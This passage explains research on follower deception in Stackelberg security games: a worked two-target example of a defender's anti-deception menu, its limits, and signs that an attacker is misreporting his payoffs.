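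*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) examines how a leader can do better than trusting what she has learned about the follower. The leader commits in advance to a policy that assigns a strategy to each type of follower she might seem to face. She chooses the policy so that followers gain nothing by lying about their type, even if this means responding less well to some honest followers.

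Suppose the fine is in place and the attacker's reward at target 1 is either 8 or 10. A trusting defender guards target 2 for 40% of the time against anyone who behaves as if his reward is 10. Both types of attacker then behave that way, and she gets −1 from each. She could instead announce that she will guard target 2 very slightly more than 40% of the time against such an attacker. An attacker whose reward really is 10 would then prefer target 1, so one whose reward is 8 would also have to attack target 1 to keep up the pretense. That would give him 0.8, while behaving honestly gives him 1.33, so he stops pretending. The defender now gets −0.78 from the attacker with a reward of 8 and −2.8 from the one with a reward of 10. This is better for her than trusting everyone if fewer than about 11% of attackers have a reward of 10.

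The menu works only if the impostor keeps up his pretence through the last attack. If he could drop it for that attack, he would strike target 2 and get 1.6. The best menu is also hard to compute in general. In random games, trusting the follower often reduced the leader's payoff only slightly, so she should estimate how much she could lose to deception before building a menu. In the two-target example she could lose 0.75, more than twice what the fine was supposed to gain.

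In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020), a follower can benefit from deceiving the leader whether the leader observes the follower's replies or, directly, the follower's payoffs. A leader who learns in a different way is therefore not necessarily safer.

An attacker who consistently acts as if he had different payoffs leaves no contradictions in the attack data, so the defender needs other evidence to detect the deception. She should be suspicious if her estimates of his payoffs closely match her own losses, or if they imply that he values a target far more than anyone would pay for what is in it. She should not count on the full benefit of a fine designed around those estimates until she has checked them against something he can't control, such as market prices or intelligence reports.
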